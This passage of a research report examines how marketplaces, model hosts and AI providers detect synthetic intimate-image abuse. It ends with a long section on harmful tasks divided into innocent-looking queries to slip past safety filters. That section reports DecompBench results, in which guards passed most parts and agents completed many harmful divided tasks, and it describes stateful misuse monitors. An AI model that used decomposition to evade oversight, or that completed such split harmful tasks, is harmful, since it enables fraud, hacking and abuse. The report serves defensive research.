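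Fiverr seems to have had trouble both finding adult gigs and acting on the ones it could find. A text search could not have found adult gigs when the only evidence was in the images. But about a third of the adult gigs in the test contained terms from the narrow list, and Fiverr says it uses keywords to flag content. Those gigs may have been waiting for review, or moderators may have seen them and left them up. The researchers gave Fiverr a list of apparent violations before they published, so it no longer had to find those gigs itself.

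### What an account's history adds

When a site can't judge a request on its own, the account's other requests may help. One bounty for a portrait model of an actress could come from a fan, but an account that has asked for models of 12 different women should be reviewed more closely. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that sites could use frequent requests to decide what to review first, although they did not test this.

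It would help only with some requesters, because many, including most buyers on MrDeepFakes, posted publicly only once. A man who opens an account only to request a fake of the presenter leaves almost no history before the harm is done.

Sellers leave more evidence than requesters do. A moderator who started from the busiest seller's account on MrDeepFakes could have found hundreds of requesters, including many who posted only once. A marketplace could trace customers the same way through a seller's private orders. If customers or targets complained about a seller, moderators could review that seller's other orders involving photographs of real people.

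Detection is harder when the seller is new. Three-quarters of the people selling sexual AI content on Fiverr had joined in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in the ordinary categories. But if 3.1% of all sellers offered adult content, only about 8% of the new ones would, so flagging sellers for a recent joining date would mostly catch newcomers doing permitted work.

A banned seller can also return under another name. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) develops methods for linking sellers' accounts by writing style, using advertisements from dark-web markets and escort sites. On Fiverr, such a method might connect a new gig with one that moderators removed. A match should only prompt a review, because honest sellers may copy each other's descriptions or have a language model write them.

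### Detection from connections between accounts

Fraud researchers have also used connections among many accounts to find organised groups. None of the five market studies tested this on synthetic intimate-image abuse, so the nearest evidence comes from other offences.

For *PromoGuardian* (2025), Li, Han and colleagues worked with Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. Organisers recruited ordinary Meituan customers to buy discounted goods for resale or to place orders that earned cashback for a dealer. Each purchase looked legitimate by itself, which makes the problem similar to a commission divided among contributors.

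The system represents customers as points in a network and connects two of them if they bought the same product on the same day and also shared something else, such as a store, a delivery contact or a promotional link. It learns what the connections around ordinary customers look like and picks out the 1.2% of customers who fit that pattern worst. It then adds other customers closely connected to them.

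On a test week of Meituan data, the system achieved 91.1% precision and 69.9% recall. The earlier method with the best combined score on these measures reached 46.7% and 47.7%. In a week of live use, precision was 93.15%, but that figure relies on Meituan's own rules for rating risky customers, so it is not an independent check. The researchers could not measure live recall because nobody knew how many fraudsters there were.

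Of the fraudsters the system missed, 85% were in groups of fewer than ten. This matters for request markets because most commissions for sexual fakes seem to involve only two people. A single connection between a requester and a seller looks the same as an order for a portrait. Network detection is more likely to find a seller with many customers, or one person running several accounts.

The people it wrongly flagged were often ordinary customers who had shopped at the same store as the fraudsters. The equivalent on Fiverr would be someone who ordered a book cover from a seller who also made sexual fakes. Meituan limited the damage with a second, rule-based check of how often flagged customers bought and how much they spent. This check rated only 479 of the 8,431 people flagged in error as medium risk or higher.

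Results were weaker when researchers had to rely on social media data. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection*, tried to identify people involved in the drug trade among 28,839 Twitter users. They scored their system with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

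The detector scored 50.7 out of 100 at identifying people involved in the trade, who made up 11.9% of the sample. A detector would score about 50 if half its flags were wrong and it missed half the people it was looking for. The score for ordinary users was 90.5, and the overall score, which averages the two, was 70.5. In a live test in January 2025, the overall score fell to 66.4.

Connections between users still helped. A language model that judged users mainly by what they had written scored 65.7 on the original data, about five points lower. Some accounts looked harmless until the researchers considered whom they had replied to. A marketplace has better information than the researchers had, since it can see payments and private orders. But abuse probably accounts for much less than 11.9% of its transactions, which makes high precision harder to achieve.

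### Wrongful flags

A flag on Fiverr can correctly identify a rule violation even when the person flagged has harmed nobody, such as an adult performer who orders synthetic images of herself. The same flag would be wrong on a site that allows adult work. A marketplace therefore needs to decide whether it is trying to detect sexual content, real people's likenesses or missing consent, because a detector with high precision for one may have low precision for another.

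Dawoud and colleagues propose that sites either require sellers who train custom models or work from reference photographs to verify consent, or prohibit reference photographs of identifiable people. Requiring consent seems better where a site permits the work. The performer would lose some time and privacy but could still place her order, while a man who had only downloaded the presenter's photographs would have to get the presenter's consent or fake it. Prohibiting the photographs would stop both of them, along with anyone who wanted an ordinary portrait.

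The penalty should also depend on the evidence. A request for sexual images that comes with a photograph of a real person justifies holding the order until someone checks it, while a connection to a suspicious seller justifies only a review. Automatic penalties are especially risky on Fiverr, where a warning lasts 90 days and two warnings for the same violation can lead to permanent suspension. A filter that repeatedly misclassified one lawful seller's work could end that person's business on the site.

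The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Fiverr reversed 17% of the appealed decisions to block users and 20% of those to restrict them. These figures don't measure how often moderation decisions are wrong, because people appeal when they think they have a good case, and someone who sells lawful adult work elsewhere may not appeal for fear of drawing attention to it.

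The European Commission also says that platforms' annual reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Fiverr's report for 2024 includes neither. Sellers appealed the rejection of 1,199 gigs that year, but Fiverr could not say how many it had restored because its systems did not let it check.

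## What generators and model hosts can detect

A marketplace's records may show that someone ordered a sexual fake, but usually not how the operator made it. Whether another company can see that step depends on where the generator runs. A company that runs an online generator receives the written instruction and any photograph of the person depicted, and its system produces the finished image. A model host has only the model file, and no company sees what an operator makes with that file on their own computer.

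Civitai both runs an online image generator and hosts files that people upload. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note that Civitai has altered the model behind its generator to stop it producing sexual images of children. But it still relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful uploads.

### Hosted generators

Microsoft has described its checks because it sued people for getting past them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns a service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, including an image generator. Automated classifiers check each instruction and result for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and rate the severity of what they find. By default, the service also rewrites instructions, partly to limit depictions of public figures. OpenAI also filters instructions and uploaded images, and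 it removed the most explicit pictures from the generator's training data.

None of these checks can establish whether the person depicted has consented. An instruction that names the presenter and asks for a nude image shows what the customer wants, but a filter for public figures may not recognise a regional broadcaster. An uploaded photograph suggests that a real person is involved, even if the customer gives no name, but it doesn't show whether the customer is that person. Checking the output can catch a sexual image produced by an innocent-sounding instruction. If the company also compared the output with the upload, it could confirm that the faces matched, but an adult performer who uploaded her own photograph would produce the same evidence as the man who uploaded the presenter's.

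Microsoft prohibits all sexually explicit content, so its filters don't need to determine consent. A company that allows adult content could, like a marketplace, either refuse to use photographs of real people or verify consent.

Microsoft also stores instructions and results for up to 30 days and looks for customers who repeatedly trigger the filters, although it lets some approved customers turn this monitoring off. Its complaint gives no error rates for any of the checks.

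Some hosted generators have hardly any checks. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude in response to a simple request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) identifies the tools as "Spaces", applications that people run through the site rather than download. Stan also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, but that figure must refer to a larger group, since one tool in nine would be 11%.

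The article *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel* also reports the study's finding that 73% of requests were sexual. Whoever counted those requests must have been able to read them, so a filter could presumably have scanned them too. The seven tools failed on a plain request, which is the easiest kind to detect.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' accounts to make prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people that December and named four of them in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often with different levels of service and payment. Users made the images, many of them sexual images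 of celebrities. The complaint has only two groups because it puts everyone who supplied the infrastructure together. This is all Microsoft's account, and the claims in the complaint are allegations, not court findings.

In this network, the users were the generator operators. The creators and providers gave them access to a generator whose owner was trying to control it. There is little need for that role on the 4chan board, where most operators seem to use open-weight models.

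Microsoft alleges that the suppliers also gave detailed instructions for making harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities. If so, they knew what some customers wanted, even if they never saw individual requests.

In its complaint, Microsoft accuses four of the seven users it describes of making non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. It says the other three did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft could probably distinguish the two groups because it had evidence of what each user had generated.

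Microsoft had access to the evidence, but it says the network made thousands of harmful images despite the filters. Microsoft's account records would also have first identified customers who were themselves victims, because the network was misusing their accounts.

Microsoft needed more than its own logs to identify the people responsible. After it used a court order to seize a website that the network depended on, members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. By February 2025 the company had identified several members and was preparing to refer them to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

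### What a host can learn from a file's description

Model hosts mainly review the name, description, tags, suggested keywords and sample images that uploaders provide with a file. This can work well when uploaders are open about what they have made, but it works badly when the description is false or missing. Using only what uploaders provided, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 likeness models, so Civitai could have compiled a similar list itself.

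The training photographs would be better evidence of whose face a model reproduces, but people normally upload the finished model file without them. A host receives the photographs only if it also trains models for its users, and it can then check them as a hosted generator would.

Some LoRA files include a record of their training. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, found that fewer than a quarter of the LoRAs surveyed had a detailed record, and another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one keyword. Only 22 of the files with detailed records showed a combination of settings that the researchers associate with hidden content. This is weak evidence that concealment is rare, because people who hide content have little reason to leave a detailed record.

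### Recognising a likeness from the weights

A host also has the file's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A LoRA works by adding a correction to the weights of an existing model. In one layer of the model, the correction is a table of numbers, or matrix, written ΔW. If the layer receives an input z, the LoRA adds ΔWz to the output. The matrix can be split into components, starting with the strongest:

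ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is the input direction that the LoRA responds to most strongly, u₁ is the direction of the resulting change, and σ₁ is the strength of the response. In a simple likeness model, v₁ might correspond to a person's name and u₁ to their appearance.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the input directions to find out what a LoRA depicts when its uploader has not said. The program scores words and parts of words by how closely they match the strongest input directions, without generating any images. It then combines the best matches into a short list of instructions and generates images from them with and without the LoRA. It selects the instruction whose LoRA images are most consistent with the rest and differ most from the original model's. A moderator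 receives those images and decides what to do.

The researchers assembled 164 LoRAs, taking 48 from public sites and training the other 116 themselves, using 19 real public figures and ten invented people. In one test, the program's images had to match the LoRA's true subject and not match one other subject. Precision and recall were both 98%. These figures are consistent with a test of 51 files, some depicting cartoon characters, with one missed match and one false match. The result is promising, but telling the right subject from one wrong one is much easier than identifying an unknown face.

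The program did worse when the training captions concealed the subject's name. The researchers measured the distance between its images and reference images of the subject, and counted anything up to 0.3 as a match. The average distance for real people rose from 0.078 to 0.224 on one base model and from 0.111 to 0.204 on the other. For invented people on the second model, it reached 0.358, above the cutoff for a match. The researchers also tried to defeat the program by changing how they trained the files. They tested just one such method, which worked on only 4% of the files that could still produce their subject.

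If someone uploaded a model of the presenter under a false description, the program might well produce recognisable images of her, but the moderator would still have to recognise her. The images themselves would not show whether she was real, because a model of an invented woman can produce images that are just as realistic.

The presenter could help by giving the host photographs of herself. An earlier method, PAIA, uses example images to test whether a file depicts a particular subject. In the same test of 51 files, it found every true subject but apparently made five false matches. At that rate, searching for the presenter among 100,000 unrelated files would return nearly 10,000 false matches. Such a tool would be more useful for checking a file that somebody had already reported.

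Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not show that a file is harmless. They tested LoRAs for only two base models, both image generators, and did not measure how long a search takes. A host with many new uploads each day would need to know the search time before running the program on every upload.

### Recognising a sexual purpose from the weights

Inspecting a LoRA file by generating images from it could create another abusive image of a real person, and trying to generate sexual images of children is illegal in the United States. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include staff of the child-protection organisation Thorn, therefore developed a test that never produces a finished image. They feed random noise into a model with the LoRA attached, record the activity in the model's internal layers and average the results. A simple classifier then learns which patterns are typical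 of LoRAs trained on sexual material.

The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.924 on LoRAs from Civitai. AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sexual file a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sexual one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The sample size is unclear because the paper gives a total of 1,118 files, but its two groups add up to 1,018.

The labels are a bigger problem because the researchers decided which files were sexual from their descriptions, sample images and user reports. A sexual LoRA with an innocent description and innocent samples could have been labeled non-sexual. The score therefore partly measures how well the method agrees with information hosts already have. It is weaker evidence of how well the method detects concealed files, which hosts most need to find.

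The team also tested LoRAs made to produce sexual images of children, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The classifier detected all 126, but these were split across three base models, one of which had only 18 files. A detector that missed 5% of such files would have about a 40% chance of finding all 18. For another base model, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2% of non-sexual files, which would mean about 4,200 false alarms per 100,000 such uploads. The researchers caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

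The AI Security Institute team used a method that takes less compute because it needs only the file's u₁ directions and never runs the model. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested it on harmless LoRAs of faces, asking whether it could distinguish children, young people and adults. It scored 0.993, which fell to 0.83 when they hid the subject behind a special keyword. Guessing would score about 0.5, as the team's control tests show, not the 0.33 given in the paper. The method therefore still did much better than chance, but by less than the paper suggests. Nobody has shown that it works on sexual content.

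Even a perfect detector of sexual training material would miss a likeness model trained on clothed photographs. An operator can combine such a model with a sexual model, and Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude these combinations from their study. To prevent this abuse, a host has to detect the likeness itself, and there is little evidence that it can do so from weights alone. The most direct test used 19 real people, all public figures.

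### Tracing an image back to a model

Once a fake is online, investigators can sometimes infer what kind of model made it. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that ranks likely source models, and they assigned each image to the top-ranked one. For each video, they tested five random frames and chose the model that ranked first most often.

| Content on the 4chan board | Most common source | Second most common source |
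|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic images | 42.4% (42.7% in the abstract) | 15.3% |
| Videos | 66.5% | 7.3% |

The most common source of images is a family of related models. The paper gives two figures for this family without explaining why, but they differ by only about 40 images, which doesn't affect the conclusion. A larger uncertainty is that the researchers report no test of how often the detector identifies the right model. They also left out 2,363 images in which an operator had altered only part of a real photograph, because the detector often misclassifies such images as real.

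Identifying the model family behind an image doesn't reveal the account, computer or name of the person who made it. The detector relies on traces that the model leaves in everyone's images, and thousands of people may have downloaded the same files. Even identifying the exact LoRA would lead only to a file that many people might have used.

*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a technique intended to provide more specific evidence. It tests whether the model behind an online service derives from a particular LoRA, using only images requested from that service. This could help show that a commercial site was using a likeness model it had denied using. It would not help with an anonymous image on 4chan, because there is no service to request images from.

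Hosted generators can leave better evidence. Microsoft's service labels each image as its own, and the company could look for a matching request in any records it still had. But the complaint alleges that Storm-2139's software could replace this label, so an image without it may still have come from the service.

### How much production no provider can watch

The four most common sources on the 4chan board are all open-weight models or families of them. Together they account for about 64% of the 21,742 images and videos that Cui and colleagues tried to attribute. Companies may still have been able to see some of these being made, because people can also run open-weight models through websites, on Hugging Face or through a developer's own paid service, where whoever runs the service can check what they do. Cui and colleagues note that many users lack the hardware needed for video, which makes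 it more likely that some of the videos came from such services.

The other 36% is also hard to interpret because it may include less common open-weight models as well as closed ones. The detector identifies the model but not where it ran, so the share of fakes made on private computers is unknown, even for this one board. That share is probably large, given how many model files and home-use guides circulate there.

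Private image generation may also be growing. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make their own images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them become more serious. If someone makes a fake at home and never posts it, the last chance of detection may have been when they downloaded a model file. Even that download would look ordinary if they used only a photograph and a general-purpose model.

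Yet local use explains only part of why so much abuse goes undetected. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used the chatbot Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 400 times the daily number of fakes they found on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough, because "sexualised" covers milder images and the board is only one of many places where people share fakes. But Grok runs on its provider's servers, where the company could have checked every instruction, upload and output.

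## Detecting a harmful task divided among many AI queries

A company that runs its own generator can check every instruction, but this does not help much if a user divides a harmful task into queries that each look harmless. Each query in this kind of task decomposition is one part of the task, like a photograph or a model file in a request market, except that one person usually plans the whole task.

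In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that users can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones, so no filter on individual answers can guarantee safety. They recommended treating misuse as a security problem, with limits on access and monitoring of users. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that testing each model separately can miss harm that becomes possible when someone uses several together.

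Most of the research since then concerns hacking, biology and office software. It shows fairly well what a company gains by remembering earlier queries, but it does not measure this for sexual images.

### The limit on any single-item check

Suppose a task has parts q₁ to qₙ. A single-item check, f, looks at one part and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to pass it. Harm, h, depends on the whole set. A divided task succeeds when:

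f(q₁) = f(q₂) = … = f(qₙ) = 0, but h(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) = 1

Here f may have classified every part correctly. Making it stricter does not help if innocent users send the same queries, because its output depends only on the query. If it flags the abuser, it also flags everyone else who sent the same query.

In practice, a query may be common in innocent work but slightly more common in harmful tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give the limit for this case. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between innocent queries and the parts of harmful tasks. To find TV, take any set of possible queries and compare how often each group's queries fall into it. TV is the largest difference for any such set. For every check that sees one query at a time:

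share of harmful parts flagged − share of innocent queries flagged ≤ TV

The limit holds because a check chooses a set of queries to flag, and the left-hand side is the difference for that set, which can't be larger than the largest difference for any set. A check that decides partly at random is an average of such choices, so the same limit applies.

Suppose 50% of innocent queries are of type A, 30% of type B and 20% of type C, and that the shares for harmful parts are 45%, 30% and 25%. TV is then 5 percentage points. The best check flags every type C query, which catches 25% of the harmful parts and 20% of the innocent queries. A more capable model could not widen that gap, because the queries themselves set the limit. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves an equivalent limit for data leaking between customers of a shared AI system, and shows that the best check reaches it.

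Dividing a task can leave TV above zero. Hu and Wang tested a detector for finding malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. When they only split an attack into pieces, the detector scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 (guessing scores 0.5). The AUROC fell to about 0.50 when each piece also resembled ordinary traffic. Joining the pieces into one long text did not improve detection. A different monitor, which scored whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into one object, separated harmful from innocent traffic perfectly.

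A monitor with memory can therefore gain in two ways. It can add up weak signals, since six independent parts that each differ from innocent traffic by 5 percentage points could together differ by up to about 26 (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). It can also detect an unusual combination of entirely ordinary parts, but only if it checks for the right connection between them.

### How often the parts pass

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can operate software such as databases, file storage and messaging. It measures how well harmful tasks escape notice when they are divided. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or falsifying audit records.

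A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average. The researchers showed each part on its own to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the parts safe. Human judgement agreed with each guard on at least 94% of a sample of 150 parts, so the guards were not simply missing obvious harm.

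The agents also refused much less often when tasks were divided. Six of the seven agents tested refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the undivided tasks, but refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. The same six fully completed at most 2.8% of the undivided tasks and between 42.7% and 68.3% of the divided ones. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes in using the software. The agents started each part with no memory of the conversation about earlier parts, much as if the parts had come from different accounts.

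The researchers designed the tasks so that the parts would look benign. The 97% figure therefore shows what a divided task can look like, and real offenders may divide tasks less carefully.

It might seem that a guard which flags 3% of parts would still catch a fair number of six-part tasks. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

But innocent jobs also have parts. If the guard flags 3% of those too, 17% of innocent six-part jobs will produce a flag, so a flag is no evidence of harm. If it flags only 1% of innocent parts, about 6% of innocent jobs will produce a flag. A flag is then almost three times as likely for a harmful task as for an innocent one, which makes it useful but weak evidence. Real flags are probably not independent, because the parts of a task often share a subject. Flags would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, and the 17%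 would be too high.

### Memory within a conversation

A stateful monitor evaluates queries together. The simplest kind stores only the current conversation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed "lightweight sequential monitors". Each time a new request arrives, a language model rereads the requests so far and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal. The monitor raises an alert when the estimate passes a threshold.

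Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared these monitors with others in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, testing 17 set-ups in all. They used simulated transcripts of an agent working through divided tasks, based on 582 harmful and 583 innocent examples. They set thresholds so that at most 10% of innocent transcripts caused an alert.

Two versions of Chen and colleagues' monitor caught 94% and 95% of the harmful transcripts. With the same underlying model, a monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78%, and one given the whole conversation caught 96%. Memory clearly helped, but the 78% is surprisingly high compared with DecompBench, where guards flagged about 3% of parts. Some of the difference comes from this test's generous allowance for false alarms and from counting an alert anywhere in a transcript as a detection. The parts in this test probably also revealed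 more about their purpose.

Many of the alerts came early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alert fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. It did in only 17% of harmful transcripts for the monitor that read the whole conversation, and in 50% for the best design. Almost all the other alerts came sooner, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alert can prevent the harm, but a company that acts on it may block someone for a step that an innocent user would also take.

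### Memory across an account

A monitor that stores only the current conversation starts over whenever the user opens a new one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, describes a test of a monitor that keeps a record for each account.

A small classifier scores every query for harmfulness. The monitor stores up to 30 of each account's highest-scoring queries, however old they are, and drops the rest. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the stored ones together and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is "harmful", the company refuses that user's later requests. Keeping the most suspicious queries works better than keeping the latest ones, because a long run of innocent queries does not push the suspicious ones out.

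The researchers tested this monitor on parts of biology questions. The harmful parts came from questions that AI models normally refuse, and the innocent parts from questions they answer. The test was demanding because the innocent users were asking about the same subject. The account record raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two language models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, which the researchers had trained on examples of divided tasks.

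When the monitor was set to catch 90% of harmful users, most of its alerts were still wrong. Its precision (the share of alerts that were right) was 18.7% when one in ten of a harmful user's queries was harmful and 17.4% when one in 4,000 was, so adding innocent queries did little to hide the harmful ones. Over the same range, the precision of the check on single queries fell from 15.6% to almost zero. However, that check appears to have been scored on queries rather than users, so its precision would have fallen anyway as harmful queries became rarer.

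Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, store something different. Experts first list the components that someone would need for each kind of harmful project. After each session, a language model examines what the AI produced and marks which components it supplied. The monitor combines the marks from all of the account's sessions:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ

Each v is a row of zeros and ones showing which components one session supplied, and V, the account's record, has a one wherever any session has a one. If one session supplied the first of four components and another supplied the third, V is 1, 0, 1, 0. The monitor raises an alert when V contains a chosen share of the components for any project. Repeated requests for the same component don't change V, and neither do innocent sessions unless they supply a listed component.

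On a test set of 336 cases, checking each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Another method, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages much as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' monitor does, caught 72.0%. These percentages fit a test with 168 attacks, in which Magnet would have caught 126 and the other method 121. That difference is small, so the test is good evidence for keeping a record of the account but little evidence about which record is best. Magnet also recognises only the kinds of project that experts have described in advance, and the test covered just two of them.

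### Memory across linked accounts

A record of each account's requests won't reveal a harmful task if its parts come from several accounts. The monitor described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups requests by content, regardless of which account sent them.

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
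2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the averages of existing groups. It adds the request to the closest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
4. Each group stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
5. If the new request scores high, or if the group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones. It then decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

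Comparing each request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The second model processes only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among innocent conversations. With ten innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns while refusing a request in 2.35% to 3.09% of innocent conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% of campaigns, with false alarms in 2.72% of innocent conversations. With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of innocent conversations.

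The advantage is modest, and the researchers say it narrows as innocent traffic grows. On a large AI service, the ratio of innocent to harmful traffic is probably far higher than 100 to one. Even at the 1.47% rate, a service with a million innocent conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them.

The method works because parts of a divided task tend to retain some trace of their common goal. Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. The monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to get past an AI model's refusals, because people made similar attempts across sessions and accounts.

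### What AI companies report about linking accounts

AI companies link accounts in practice, but their public reports describe particular investigations and give little basis for estimating how many cases the companies miss. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty victims and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

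In the June 2025 edition of its report series *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described banning accounts associated with several suspected schemes to obtain remote jobs by deception. It could not determine where the people were, but their behaviour matched activity that others had publicly attributed to North Korean schemes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for social media posts, code to automate logins and help formatting lists of usernames. Any of these requests could be ordinary office work, but the same accounts also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, which revealed more about the operation.

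Similar content does not always show that accounts are linked. In another report in the series, OpenAI found that an account connected with one influence operation had posted images that another operation had shared earlier, but it did not consider this enough to prove that the two operations were connected. Similar caution is needed when an automatic monitor groups accounts by content, because two people can use the same material without working together.

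Some users also divide their work among companies. OpenAI noted in the October 2025 edition that it was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several AI models, and in the February 2026 edition that they may use different models at different stages. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had previously disrupted the same actor that Anthropic had recently flagged. Companies can therefore sometimes connect activity on different services, at least after both have investigated it. Recognising a divided task in progress is much harder when each company has only some of the queries.

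| What the monitor remembers | Evidence that memory helps | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Harmful transcripts caught rose from 78% to 96% (Pramod and colleagues) | Parts in other conversations |
| One account | Attacks caught rose from 44.6% to 75.0% (Isak and Dressman) | Parts from other accounts |
| Linked accounts | Campaigns caught rose from 55% to 65.8% (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues) | Parts sent to other companies |
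| Several companies | Individual investigations, but no detection rate in these studies | Anything on a private computer |

Each row compares a monitor that had the extra memory with one that lacked it. The percentages come from different tests, with different tasks and false-alarm rates, so they do not show that remembering a conversation works better than linking accounts.

### How many alerts would be right

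Most of these tests contain far more abuse than a real service would. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an abuser, and a monitor catches 90% of abusers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users there are 100 abusers, of whom it flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent users. The share of alerts that are right is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor would score very well on most benchmarks, but more than 99% of the people it flags would have done nothing wrong. At the 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, only about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

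An alert still raises the chance that a user is an abuser from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That may justify a closer look, but not an automatic ban.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. If it also catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users, 81 abusers and about 100 innocent people would remain flagged, so about 45% of the remaining alerts would be correct. Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a nurse who asks about poisons for work may look suspicious to both a language model and a tired reviewer.

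The result also depends heavily on where a company looks. About a fifth of the posts on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied were requests for fakes, so a filter with the same error rates would be right about 96% of the time when it flagged a post as a request. Finding requests on such a board therefore takes a much less accurate filter than finding the few users of a general AI service who are dividing a harmful task.

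### The privacy cost of remembering

To connect a query with one from last month, a company has to keep some record of the earlier query. It does not know in advance which users will be abusers, so it must keep records about everyone. Keeping them for longer than Microsoft's 30 days would let a company connect more queries, but would also expose more of its customers' private activity if someone stole the records or an employee misused them.

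Sexual content makes this more serious. An adult performer who creates images of herself might not want a company to store them with her legal name. A woman who finds a fake image of herself might ask an AI model how to get it removed, and upload it as evidence. Her queries could resemble those of the person who made it, and a mistaken alert could lead a stranger to examine the image.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They also tested transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions rather than the user's request still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. Some people might therefore face an investigation over requests that the AI had already declined.

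Companies can reduce the privacy risk by storing less. Magnet needs only the marks for each session and could in principle work without keeping the conversations. The marks would still be sensitive, since they list suspicious things an account has obtained. A reviewer would also find it hard to correct a mistake without the original text. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the marks for longer and the text only for accounts that have caused an alert.

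Linking accounts requires more personal information. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device characteristics or internet addresses could link one person's accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, which would make disposable accounts more expensive. These measures would also affect people who have good reasons to remain anonymous. Internet addresses can also mistakenly link different people's accounts, because everyone in a household or student residence may share one.

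### Do the findings apply to request markets?

The formal limit applies to any fragment, whether it comes from an AI query or a person. This is why even a perfect check of the page alone could not distinguish a fan's "safe for work" bounty from an identical one posted by an abuser.

The detection rates in this section cannot be assumed to apply to synthetic intimate-image abuse, because the studies tested hacking, biology questions, software agents and similar tasks. DecompBench includes a category for personal targeting and harassment, with examples such as publishing an employee's private details, but none of its eight categories is synthetic intimate-image abuse. A monitor that catches 75% of attacks in one of these tests might do much better or much worse with photographs and likeness models.

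People in request markets also often know what they are contributing to, whereas an AI model given one part of a divided task may have no information about the rest. On the 4chan board, the harm is usually visible in a single post, so checking each post on its own could find it. Such a board stays active because its users are willing to help and its operators let them, and better detection would not change either of these.

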